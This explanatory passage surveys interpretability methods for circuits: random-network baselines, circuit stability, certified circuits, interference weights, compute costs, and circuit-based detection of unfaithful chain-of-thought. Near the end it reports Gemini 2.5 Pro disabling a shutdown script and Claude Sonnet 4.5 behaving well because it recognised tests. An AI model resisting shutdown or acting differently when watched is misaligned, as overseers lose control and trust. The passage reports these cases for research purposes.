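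A discovery method may also find a convincing circuit where none exists. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard software reported brain activity related to emotions, because the analysis made thousands of comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper argues that interpretability has the same weakness and cites work that found many incompatible circuits in toy models, including networks with random weights.

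The paper's demonstration uses simpler tools than circuit discovery. It trains a small classifier on the internal values of a language model with random weights, and the classifier can partly tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The language model had learned nothing about sentiment, but its internal values still depended on the words in the review.

The proposed remedy is to rerun the whole method on copies of the network with random weights. With 20 copies, the trained network has a 1 in 21 chance, or just under 5%, of beating them all by luck. Copies with completely random weights are easy to beat, so researchers can also randomise a single block or use a half-trained version of the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several of these checks need no retraining and take about as much compute as one run of the model.

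These checks can show that a circuit depends on what the model learned, but not that it is the only circuit that fits. If several fit equally well, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

### Which tests support which claim

To establish that a model follows the steps in an explanation, researchers need to change an intermediate value and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Removing parts can't establish this. Researchers often copy the new value from another input and report the share of correct predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers this measure more discriminating than ordinary faithfulness, but warns that two incompatible explanations can both score well. An even more demanding test is to predict a specific wrong answer, as in the tests on 36 + 59.

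| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| These parts can produce the behaviour | High faithfulness on new prompts with at least two kinds of replacement value, and much lower scores for other circuits of the same size |
| The model relies on these parts | Ablating them in the full model does far more damage than ablating random sets of the same size |
| The circuit explains individual answers | Agreement on each prompt, measured separately for the model's right and wrong answers |
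| No other part matters | Small completeness gaps even after a search for the worst case, with the extent of the search stated |
| The model follows these steps | Changing a step in the full model produces the specific output that the explanation predicts |
| One circuit is better than another | The same ranking at equal size under several replacement values, with a difference larger than the noise |
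| A discovery method finds real circuits | It recovers known circuits in purpose-built models and finds nothing comparable in random networks |

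## Checking how far the result holds beyond the chosen inputs

In Anthropic's early days, one of its researchers tried to work out how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions. The researcher soon found patterns and partial explanations, but they did not hold on the full training distribution, where the same components had other functions, which were often their main ones. The investigation was casual, so it only suggests that explanations based on narrow inputs may not hold more broadly.

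Testing a circuit on other inputs can show whether the explanation still holds and, separately, whether the circuit's parts also do other work. A head that copies names may do so in every kind of sentence and also copy dates. The explanation then holds widely, but removing the head has side effects. A neuron may be active only in CSS code, yet an explanation that fits its behavior before "px" may fail before "em".

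The same researcher worried much more about explanations that hold only on narrow data than about incomplete explanations of the whole model, because the goal was to know whether a model will be safe in situations nobody has tested. Similarly, in biology, a table of which proteins block which others in a healthy cell is short and useful, but unlike a table of how strongly each protein binds, it can't be used to predict what a new protein will do.

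This is a serious objection to using a narrow circuit to predict untested behaviour. It matters less if the question is about the chosen inputs themselves, as when someone debugs a known failure. Even a researcher who wants a global account usually starts from examples, just as a programmer reverse-engineering software runs it and watches what it does.

### When different data gives a different circuit

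Circuits often change with the prompts, as Rai and colleagues found when they varied four standard tasks. Just paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed EAP-IG circuits in work by Méloux and colleagues, cited in *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026). The amount of change may also be informative, since Sun found that circuit stability predicts how well a model generalises.

But a different circuit does not necessarily mean a different mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by varying word frequency while keeping the task the same. Each prompt contained, in order, five words, a target word, ten distractors and the first five words again, and the model had to produce the target. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from a single frequency band, based on the models' training text. A fifth condition mixed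 the bands in proportion to natural frequency.

They ran ACDC, the search that removes edges one by one, three times per condition on fresh words. Across five Pythia models, this gave 75 circuits. In the table, overlap is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

| Model size | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
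|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
| 160 million | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| 410 million | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
| 1 billion | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared little more than a third of their edges, but circuits from the same band overlapped almost as little. On average, the circuits also worked nearly as well on the other bands as on their own. The low overlap between bands therefore doesn't show that the model handles rare and common words differently.

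The circuits also shared a core set of edges. Those found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. Edges found in all five conditions kept only 14% to 71%, and the figure was lowest in the largest model. If the model has several interchangeable routes for a step, each search may keep a different one, so keeping only the edges found in every condition can remove all of those routes.

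A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results. Both experiments used one family of models and varied only word frequency, so they don't show that differences between circuits are usually superficial.

### Several mechanisms or several descriptions of one

When two sets of inputs give different circuits, the model may be using two mechanisms, or the search may have found two valid descriptions of the same one. The most direct test is to run each circuit on the other's inputs. If each performs about as well there as the circuit found on those inputs, there is little reason to believe the model uses two mechanisms.

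Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that this test can detect a real difference. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the first token, the model must either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Ablations in six models confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and that recalling the table depended on MLP layers. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and their accuracy on the other rule was 58%, compared with 50% for guessing between the two rules' answers.

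One-way transfer is harder to interpret. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on rare words. The average in the table doesn't show this difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size, because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. In the agreement task, rare words didn't consistently give larger circuits, and the direction of the advantage reversed in four of the five models. Comparing circuits of equal size would rule out size as an explanation. Rai and colleagues did keep the same share of edges in every circuit, so size can't explain their 86 one-way transfers.

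If a circuit consists of edges, the test should also cut every edge outside it, including those that start at a unit in the circuit. A test that keeps these edges is so lenient that even poor circuits will seem to transfer. In the largest model, keeping all the outgoing edges of every unit in the five-condition core raised the core's accuracy by 85 percentage points.

Swapping internal values between inputs can add evidence, depending on where the swap happens. Bayat Makou and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last token from one prompt to another. In the four larger models, the output became the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. This figure is for the layer where the swap worked best, which was late in each network. The model may already have computed the target by then, so the result is stronger evidence that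 the answer has a common format across bands than that the model computes it in the same way. Swaps at earlier steps, such as where the model matches the repeated words, would be more informative.

A third possibility is that the model contains duplicate mechanisms and each search finds a different one. Removing the circuits separately and then together could reveal this. In the Pythia models, removing any single circuit reduced accuracy to below 0.5%, which is evidence against a complete spare copy outside that circuit. The model could still have spare routes for individual steps, and the corrupted values used to remove a circuit might have disrupted a copy that would otherwise have worked.

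### Guaranteeing that a circuit survives small input changes

Tests on more prompts can't cover every input. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a way to prove that a circuit is faithful over a continuous range of inputs. The method joins the full network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output, then checks whether any input in the range makes the two outputs differ by more than a chosen tolerance. To find the circuit, the method removes one part of the network at a time and keeps the removal only if the verifier proves that the difference stays within the tolerance.

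The experiments used four small vision networks and compared the certified circuits with those found by an ordinary search, which checks the tolerance only on the original images. The certified circuits always stayed within the tolerance over the whole range, and the table shows how often the ordinary search's circuits did.

| Task | Parts in certified circuit | Allowed change to each input value | Allowed output difference | Ordinary circuits that passed | Time per certified circuit |
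|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 15.8 of 31 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 19.2 of 72 | 0.015 | 2.0 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 29.6 of 48 | 0.001 | 5.0 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 6.8 of 8 | 0.005 | 0.92 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The certified circuits were only slightly larger than the ordinary ones, so the guarantee mainly took more time. But each circuit's guarantee covers only tiny changes to three images. For the three classification tasks, the tolerance applies to the right class's logit, and a difference of 2 can change the odds by a factor of about seven. A circuit could therefore satisfy the guarantee and still give a different answer from the full network.

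The verifier can also check whether a circuit holds when the excluded parts are replaced with any values they could take on inputs within the range. Circuits found by replacing those parts with zeros or averages passed this stricter test in only 33% to 63% of cases.

Current verifiers can't handle large language models. Even if they could, this kind of guarantee would cover only small numerical changes to the input. Replacing "Mary" with "Susan" or making a sentence passive changes the input too much to be covered.

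### Guaranteeing that the dataset gives the same circuit

Anani and colleagues address a different worry, that adding or removing a few examples would have produced a different circuit. Their method works with any discovery algorithm:

1. Make 1,000 random samples of the dataset, deleting each example with probability p.
2. Find a circuit on every sample.
3. Keep a part if the results show, with high statistical confidence, that its chance of selection is above a threshold τ. Reject it if its chance of exclusion is above τ.
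4. Leave the remaining, undecided parts out of the circuit.

The guarantee covers up to r insertions, deletions or substitutions, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

The formula is based on how often the changed examples can affect the result. A random sample omits all r of them with probability pʳ, and then the changes have no effect. A part's chance of selection can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. Suppose p is 0.6 and τ is 0.95. One change can lower the chance by at most 0.4, so it stays above 0.55 and most runs still select the part. Two changes could lower it by 0.64, to 0.31, which is below one half, so r is 1.

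The proof by Anani and colleagues shows only that most runs would still select each certified part after the dataset changes, which is weaker than their claim that the certified circuit "provably remains unchanged". In the example, if a part's chance of selection fell to 0.55, it would no longer reach the threshold of 0.95, and repeating the whole procedure on the changed dataset would leave it out.

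For ResNet-101, an image classifier, the guarantee covered one change to a set of 50 images. For GPT-2 small, on year completion and two versions of the Mary-and-John task, it covered 8 to 59 changes to sets of 100 prompts, at 99.9% confidence. It reached 59 only at p = 0.99, where an average sample contains one prompt and about 37% of samples contain none. At that setting, the method certifies parts that the algorithm selects almost regardless of the data.

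Leaving out the unstable parts made the circuits smaller. On new prompts of the original kinds, the certified circuits in GPT-2 small matched ordinary EAP-IG circuits' best accuracy of 100% while using 38% to 75% fewer edges. The extra computation can also be modest. In ResNet-101, 1,000 samples took 2.4 times as long as a single run, because the method calculates each image's scores once and reuses them.

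The results on unusual images are less convincing evidence of faithfulness. On photographs chosen to fool image classifiers, the certified circuits were right 94% of the time and the full network only 7%, so the circuits don't explain what the network does on these images. Each circuit was also tested only on images of its own class, so one that always output "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles.

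Neither type of guarantee shows that the circuit is the only valid one, or that its parts do no other work.

### Weights that matter on no real input

Virtual weights, which connect features in the same way on every input, could help turn local explanations into a global one, but superposition makes them hard to interpret. Suppose one feature writes the direction (1, 0), and two later features read (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Its virtual weights to them are 1 and 0.8. The second weight may exist only because the two reading directions overlap in a space with few dimensions, and not because the connection is useful to the model.

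Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections *interference weights* and suspect that they are the main obstacle to analysing whole models. Attribution graphs largely avoid them by showing only the features active on one prompt, but the problem returns when a researcher looks at all the weights.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread) describes an example from a trained one-layer transformer. To complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model must predict "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The model still completes the word correctly because other contributions outweigh this one.

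A weight's size is therefore a poor guide to its purpose. The researchers also measured how much each weight changes the model's output distribution and whether removing it improves or worsens predictions. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output increased the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% increased it by 0.1. But this still left a large model to explain. Writing out every connection had turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights, and more than 2.9 million of those were helpful. Some harmful weights also had large effects, so no simple cut-off separated them from the helpful ones.

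Both measurements are averages over data, so even this global account depends on which inputs are included. A connection that looks like interference on Python code may be essential on French text, and one that is harmless on all ordinary text could still matter on a strange prompt. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. They think it likely that alignment research can mostly ignore these weights, but say this needs serious scrutiny. An auditor worried about deliberate attacks has good reason to keep interference weights in the analysis.

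### A procedure for testing side effects

Before testing a circuit on other inputs, a researcher should fix its parts, its replacement values and any planned edit. Adjusting them for each new dataset would test the search method instead. The tests can then go from similar inputs to very different ones:

1. **Held-out variants.** Test new words in the same templates, then new wordings, lengths and orders. Search for a separate circuit on each variant, and test circuits of equal size in both directions. Repeat each search at least three times to learn how much the results vary by chance.
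2. **Other tasks.** Ablate the circuit in the full model and measure the damage to unrelated tasks. Compare this with the damage to the circuit's own task and with the effect of ablating other circuits of the same size. Li and Subramani found that this last comparison can show almost no difference.
3. **Broad text.** Run the original and edited models on a large random sample of ordinary text and calculate the KL divergence at every token. Sample separately from text close to the target, such as HTML for a CSS circuit, because shared parts are most likely there.
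4. **The worst cases.** Report a high percentile, such as the 99.9th, alongside the mean, and read the passages with the largest changes. They may reveal what else a part does.

A low mean divergence can hide serious damage on a few tokens. Suppose an edit causes a divergence of 0.001 on 99% of tokens and 2 on the other 1%. The mean is about 0.02, the same as for an edit that causes a negligible divergence of 0.02 on every token. Vigouroux and Sharkey's swap of the numpy and pandas completions kept the divergence below 0.1 on most other tokens, but a user would also need to know how high it was on the rest.

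The sample has to be large enough to contain rare failures. If an edit damages 1% of passages, a random sample of 100 passages will miss the problem 37% of the time, and a sample of 300 will miss it about 5% of the time. Tokens from the same passage tend to fail together, so thousands of tokens from a few documents can't replace a sample of many documents. Testing on random text also reveals little about inputs designed to cause a failure, so finding those requires a deliberate search.

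## Choosing a method for a given question and budget

A forward pass, which is one run of a model on one prompt, is a convenient unit for comparing how much computation methods need. A backward pass, which computes gradients, takes about twice as much. Vigouroux and Sharkey use this approximation in their estimates.

### Counting forward passes

Patching every edge in GPT-2 small takes 32,491 forward passes for each prompt pair. Syed and colleagues left it out of their comparisons on that model because it took too much computation. Edge attribution patching (EAP) takes two forward passes and one backward pass, equivalent to about four forward passes, which is roughly 8,100 times less computation. EAP-IG, which averages the gradients over five blended prompts, takes a forward and a backward pass for each blend, bringing the total to the equivalent of about 17 forward passes. For 200 prompt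 pairs, the totals are equivalent to about 800 forward passes for EAP, 3,400 for EAP-IG and 6.5 million for patching every edge.

Measured times show a similar gap. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that ACDC, the search that removes edges one by one, took about five hours to find a circuit for a single Mary-and-John prompt in GPT-2 Large. EAP and EAP-IG each took less than ten seconds.

When scoring is this fast, testing takes most of the time. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) improves the straight-line estimate by also measuring how the gradient changes. In a model with 410 million parameters, this increases the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds. Correcting only the suspicious edges adds at most 20% to EAP's running time. Testing the circuits' faithfulness at a range of sizes took 12 to 24 minutes, whichever method had scored the edges. A researcher who plans to run that test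 therefore saves little time by choosing the crudest scoring method.

Reading the circuit also takes time, and how much depends on the faithfulness the question requires. In a version of GPT-2 small with further training, Elimadi needed 1,000 edges to reach 85% faithfulness on the Mary-and-John task, 4,000 to reach 90% and 16,000 to reach 95%. These are the first sizes that passed on a coarse grid, so the true minimums may be lower. But 16,000 is about half the model's edges, too many to interpret one by one.

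With learned masks, a larger dataset hardly changes the total compute, because the number of training steps is fixed. Each step needs about five forward passes per example: one for the full model, one for the corrupted values, and the equivalent of three to run the masked model and compute its gradients. In the timings by Bhaskar and colleagues on GPT-2 small, training took 51 minutes for 100,000 examples, while EAP took about 0.12 seconds per example. Masks are therefore faster beyond about 25,000 examples. Few templated tasks need that many, so the usual reason to choose masks is that they find better circuits. As *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) notes, researchers can also split the training across several processors, which helped them apply masks to a 13-billion-parameter model.

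### Training once or once per target

A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a 2-billion-parameter model uses about 4 × 10¹¹ operations to process a 100-token prompt. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations, or about a billion of those forward passes. Each graph then needs a backward pass for every feature it traces. With a limit of 7,500 features, those backward passes add the equivalent of 15,000 forward passes per prompt.

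Whether training a transcoder saves compute overall depends on the alternative. This model has about 74,000 edges, counted in the same way as GPT-2 small's. Patching them all would take 74,000 forward passes per prompt. Each transcoder graph takes about 59,000 fewer, so the compute saved matches the compute used for training after about 16,000 prompts. Attribution patching takes only four forward passes per prompt, so a transcoder never saves compute compared with it. The case for a transcoder has to be that its features are easier to interpret. A researcher who downloads a trained transcoder needs compute only for the graphs.

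Targeted parameter decomposition requires new training for every target. If each target takes 7% of the computation of a full decomposition, as CSS did, then decomposing the whole model takes less computation for 15 or more targets. This assumes that a full decomposition is possible, and the largest model for which Vigouroux and Sharkey could find one has four layers.

Decomposing a model's weights takes a lot of training, even for a tiny target. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed their 12-layer model on "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" by running 30,000 steps, each with 128 target prompts and 128 passages of ordinary text, for a total of 7.7 million sequences. Each sequence requires at least one forward pass through the original model, plus a forward and a backward pass through the decomposed one. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, the total is at least 30 million forward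 passes. Attribution patching could score every edge on the same two prompts with the equivalent of four forward passes, but it would not produce pieces of the weights that someone could remove.

| Method | User supplies | Units | Catch-all | Computation, in forward passes | Main failure | Largest model in the cited work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Prompt pairs and a metric | Heads, layers, neurons or edges | None; excluded parts get replacement values | One per unit per pair | Other parts compensate and hide a unit's importance | 12 billion parameters for single units, 1.4 billion for edge-by-edge search |
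| Gradient scores | Prompt pairs and a metric | The same, or learned features | None | About 4 per pair, or 17 with five blends | Wrong estimates where the metric levels off | 32 billion parameters |
| Learned masks | Hundreds of prompt pairs or more | Usually edges | None | About 5 per example per training step | Different random starts give different circuits | 13 billion parameters |
| Attribution graphs | One prompt and a trained transcoder | Learned features | Error nodes | About a billion once for a 2-billion-parameter model, then thousands per graph | Errors or fixed attention hide the mechanism | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size not public |
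| Targeted parameter decomposition | Target inputs and ordinary text | Rank-one pieces of weight matrices | Delta component | Tens of millions or more per target | Merged mechanisms, or duplicates left in the Delta component | 85 million non-embedding parameters |

### Explaining one surprising answer

The first thing to try is changing the prompt. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and had been told that it would be shut down before it could finish. The team read its written reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, the model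 always complied, so they didn't need to look inside it.

If no change to the prompt explains the answer, an attribution graph is the best choice for a model that already has a transcoder. If the model doesn't have one, using gradients to score individual neurons avoids the need to train one. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe methods that find a circuit for a prompt in a single forward pass, but these methods follow only the routes through attention.

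If error nodes dominate the graph at the words that matter, the researcher should give up on it. Otherwise, the best test is to predict the specific answer the original model will give when an intermediate step is changed, then make the change and check. Making an equally large change to unrelated features shows whether any disturbance would have had the same effect.

### Locating a templated skill

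For a skill such as subject-verb agreement, the best method depends on how detailed the answer needs to be. GPT-2 small has only 156 attention heads and MLP layers in total, so patching each one on 200 prompt pairs takes 31,200 forward passes. That is few enough to be practical, and patching each component directly avoids the errors of gradient estimates.

EAP-IG is a sensible method to try first for edges. Scoring every edge on 200 pairs takes 3,400 forward passes, and checking the top 500 edges by actually patching them on 20 of those pairs takes another 10,000. If the circuit is still too large or unfaithful, learned masks are worth trying, and training them from several random starts shows which edges are stable.

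The test for this case measures the circuit's faithfulness on sentence patterns not used in the search. It uses at least two kinds of replacement value and compares the circuit with slightly altered circuits of the same size.

### Removing a narrow piece of knowledge

Targeted parameter decomposition suits deleting knowledge from a small model, because its pieces are part of the weights and its training discourages side effects on ordinary text. The best evidence is for short memorised sequences such as the numpy completion. Vigouroux and Sharkey measured each subcomponent's side effects as the 99th percentile of the KL divergence on more than 100,000 tokens of general text, excluding passages that contained the target prompts. A user should also ask for the deleted knowledge in other words and in other directions, since a copy may remain in the Delta component.

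For models much larger than GPT-2 small, fine-tuning or an established editing method is the safer choice. Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that existing editing methods require the user to define the fact, for example as a subject, a relation and an object, and that several assume it is stored in particular MLP layers. Their own method needs only the inputs. This helps when a behaviour is hard to define, but someone who wants to delete a known fact can usually state it. A fair comparison would use both kinds of method on the same fact and measure how much of it survives and how much else changes.

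### Does a detailed explanation repay its cost?

The DeepMind team argues that researchers should judge interpretability by its results on practical tasks. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mostly trying to reduce reconstruction error, but concluded that this error was a poor guide to what the autoencoders were good for. They learned more from practical tests. They had expected classifiers built on a few interpretable features to work better than others on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The features were still useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for.

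Nanda's team advises starting with the simplest method that might work, though it counts attribution graphs as a standard tool for anyone who already has the transcoders. Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the measured rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well in order to pass them. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a *steering vector*, a direction in the model's internal activity associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses this example to support the team's decision to give up on complete reverse-engineering as its main goal.

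*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay by one of the researchers behind OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, defends the search for detailed mechanisms. It compares simple methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, while a proper debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once, including ones the programmer didn't know about. The essay also argues that future systems will differ from current ones, and that a safety method is more likely to keep working, or give warning before it fails, if people know why it works. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* is also optimistic about this research but calls it a "very ambitious bet".

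A reader of the essay replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that proving an answer right would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. Self-repair and heads that make the right answer less likely make even a weaker guarantee difficult. Another reader thought that the simple methods can ultimately achieve less, because optimising a model against a signal from its internals favours changes that conceal what the signal detects. A commenter on DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that demanding practical benefits within ten years may discourage the most important work, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful.

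The Sonnet example partly supports both sides. Steering produced a useful result quickly, and no circuit method had done as well. But it only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, so the 8% may be too low. It could also be too high if the steering itself caused some of the bad behaviour, and the DeepMind team considers such side effects a central difficulty. Knowing the mechanism would help to decide between these possibilities. Still, the DeepMind team's standard is the better one for choosing a method today, because a detailed circuit isn't worth the effort if a steering vector or a rewritten prompt solves the user's problem at least as well. The argument for detailed mechanisms is stronger as a reason to fund long-term research.

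### Detecting unfaithful reasoning from circuits

One recent application allows this kind of comparison. Language models often write out a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before answering. The chain is unfaithful if it doesn't reflect how the model reached the answer, for instance because the model settled on the answer first and justified it afterwards. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, built a detector for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, called CIE-Scorer, that works in four steps:

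1. In each sentence, select a few important tokens: those where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed.
2. Build an attribution graph restricted to those tokens, using transcoders that another group had already trained, and compress it into a list of numbers with a small neural network.
3. Make a second list for the sentence from the model's average internal activity in one middle layer.
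4. Link the sentences into two graphs, one from each kind of list, and measure the distance between them. A large distance counts as a sign of unfaithfulness.

Shen and colleagues trained the detector on chains that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful and compared it with 11 other methods. The table gives its accuracy and its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged chains that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful chains that the detector flags. The "best other" columns give the highest score from any competing method, so their scores don't all come from the same method.

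| Dataset | Accuracy: CIE-Scorer | Accuracy: best other | F1: CIE-Scorer | F1: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicQA (logic) | 69.0% | 57.5% | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 78.0% | 68.0% | 71.5 | 67.3 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 77.0% | 73.7% | 72.8 | 70.3 |
| HLE-Bio (biomedicine) | 78.0% | 70.2% | 79.7 | 76.2 |

The detector came first on every measure, but its lead in F1 was only 1.4 to 4.2 points. Shen and colleagues report that it led in accuracy on AQuA by 5.4 points, but the figure in their results table is 3.3.

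Selecting tokens also saved computation. CRV, an earlier circuit-based detector, traces every token and ran out of memory on LogicQA and HLE-Bio when run on a processor with 80 gigabytes. On the other two datasets, CIE-Scorer took 67.6% and 46.7% less time than CRV, though both methods require heavy computation. Asking a language model to judge the written reasoning requires neither a transcoder nor access to the internals of the model being judged, and on AQuA it came within 3.3 points of CIE-Scorer's accuracy.

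It's also unclear how much the circuits contribute to CIE-Scorer's performance. CIE-Scorer learns from labelled examples, while the competing methods, apart from CRV, are mostly fixed rules or prompted judges. The comparison lacks a simple classifier trained on the same labels and internal activity, without circuits. If that classifier did equally well, computing the attribution graphs would be unnecessary.

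The labels also limit the result, because the people who assigned them looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness and could not see the model's computation. A high score therefore means that the detector agrees with those people. A new kind of problem may need new labels. A detector trained on one dataset sometimes worked well on another, but most transfers involving AQuA achieved less than half the F1 score of a detector trained on the target dataset.
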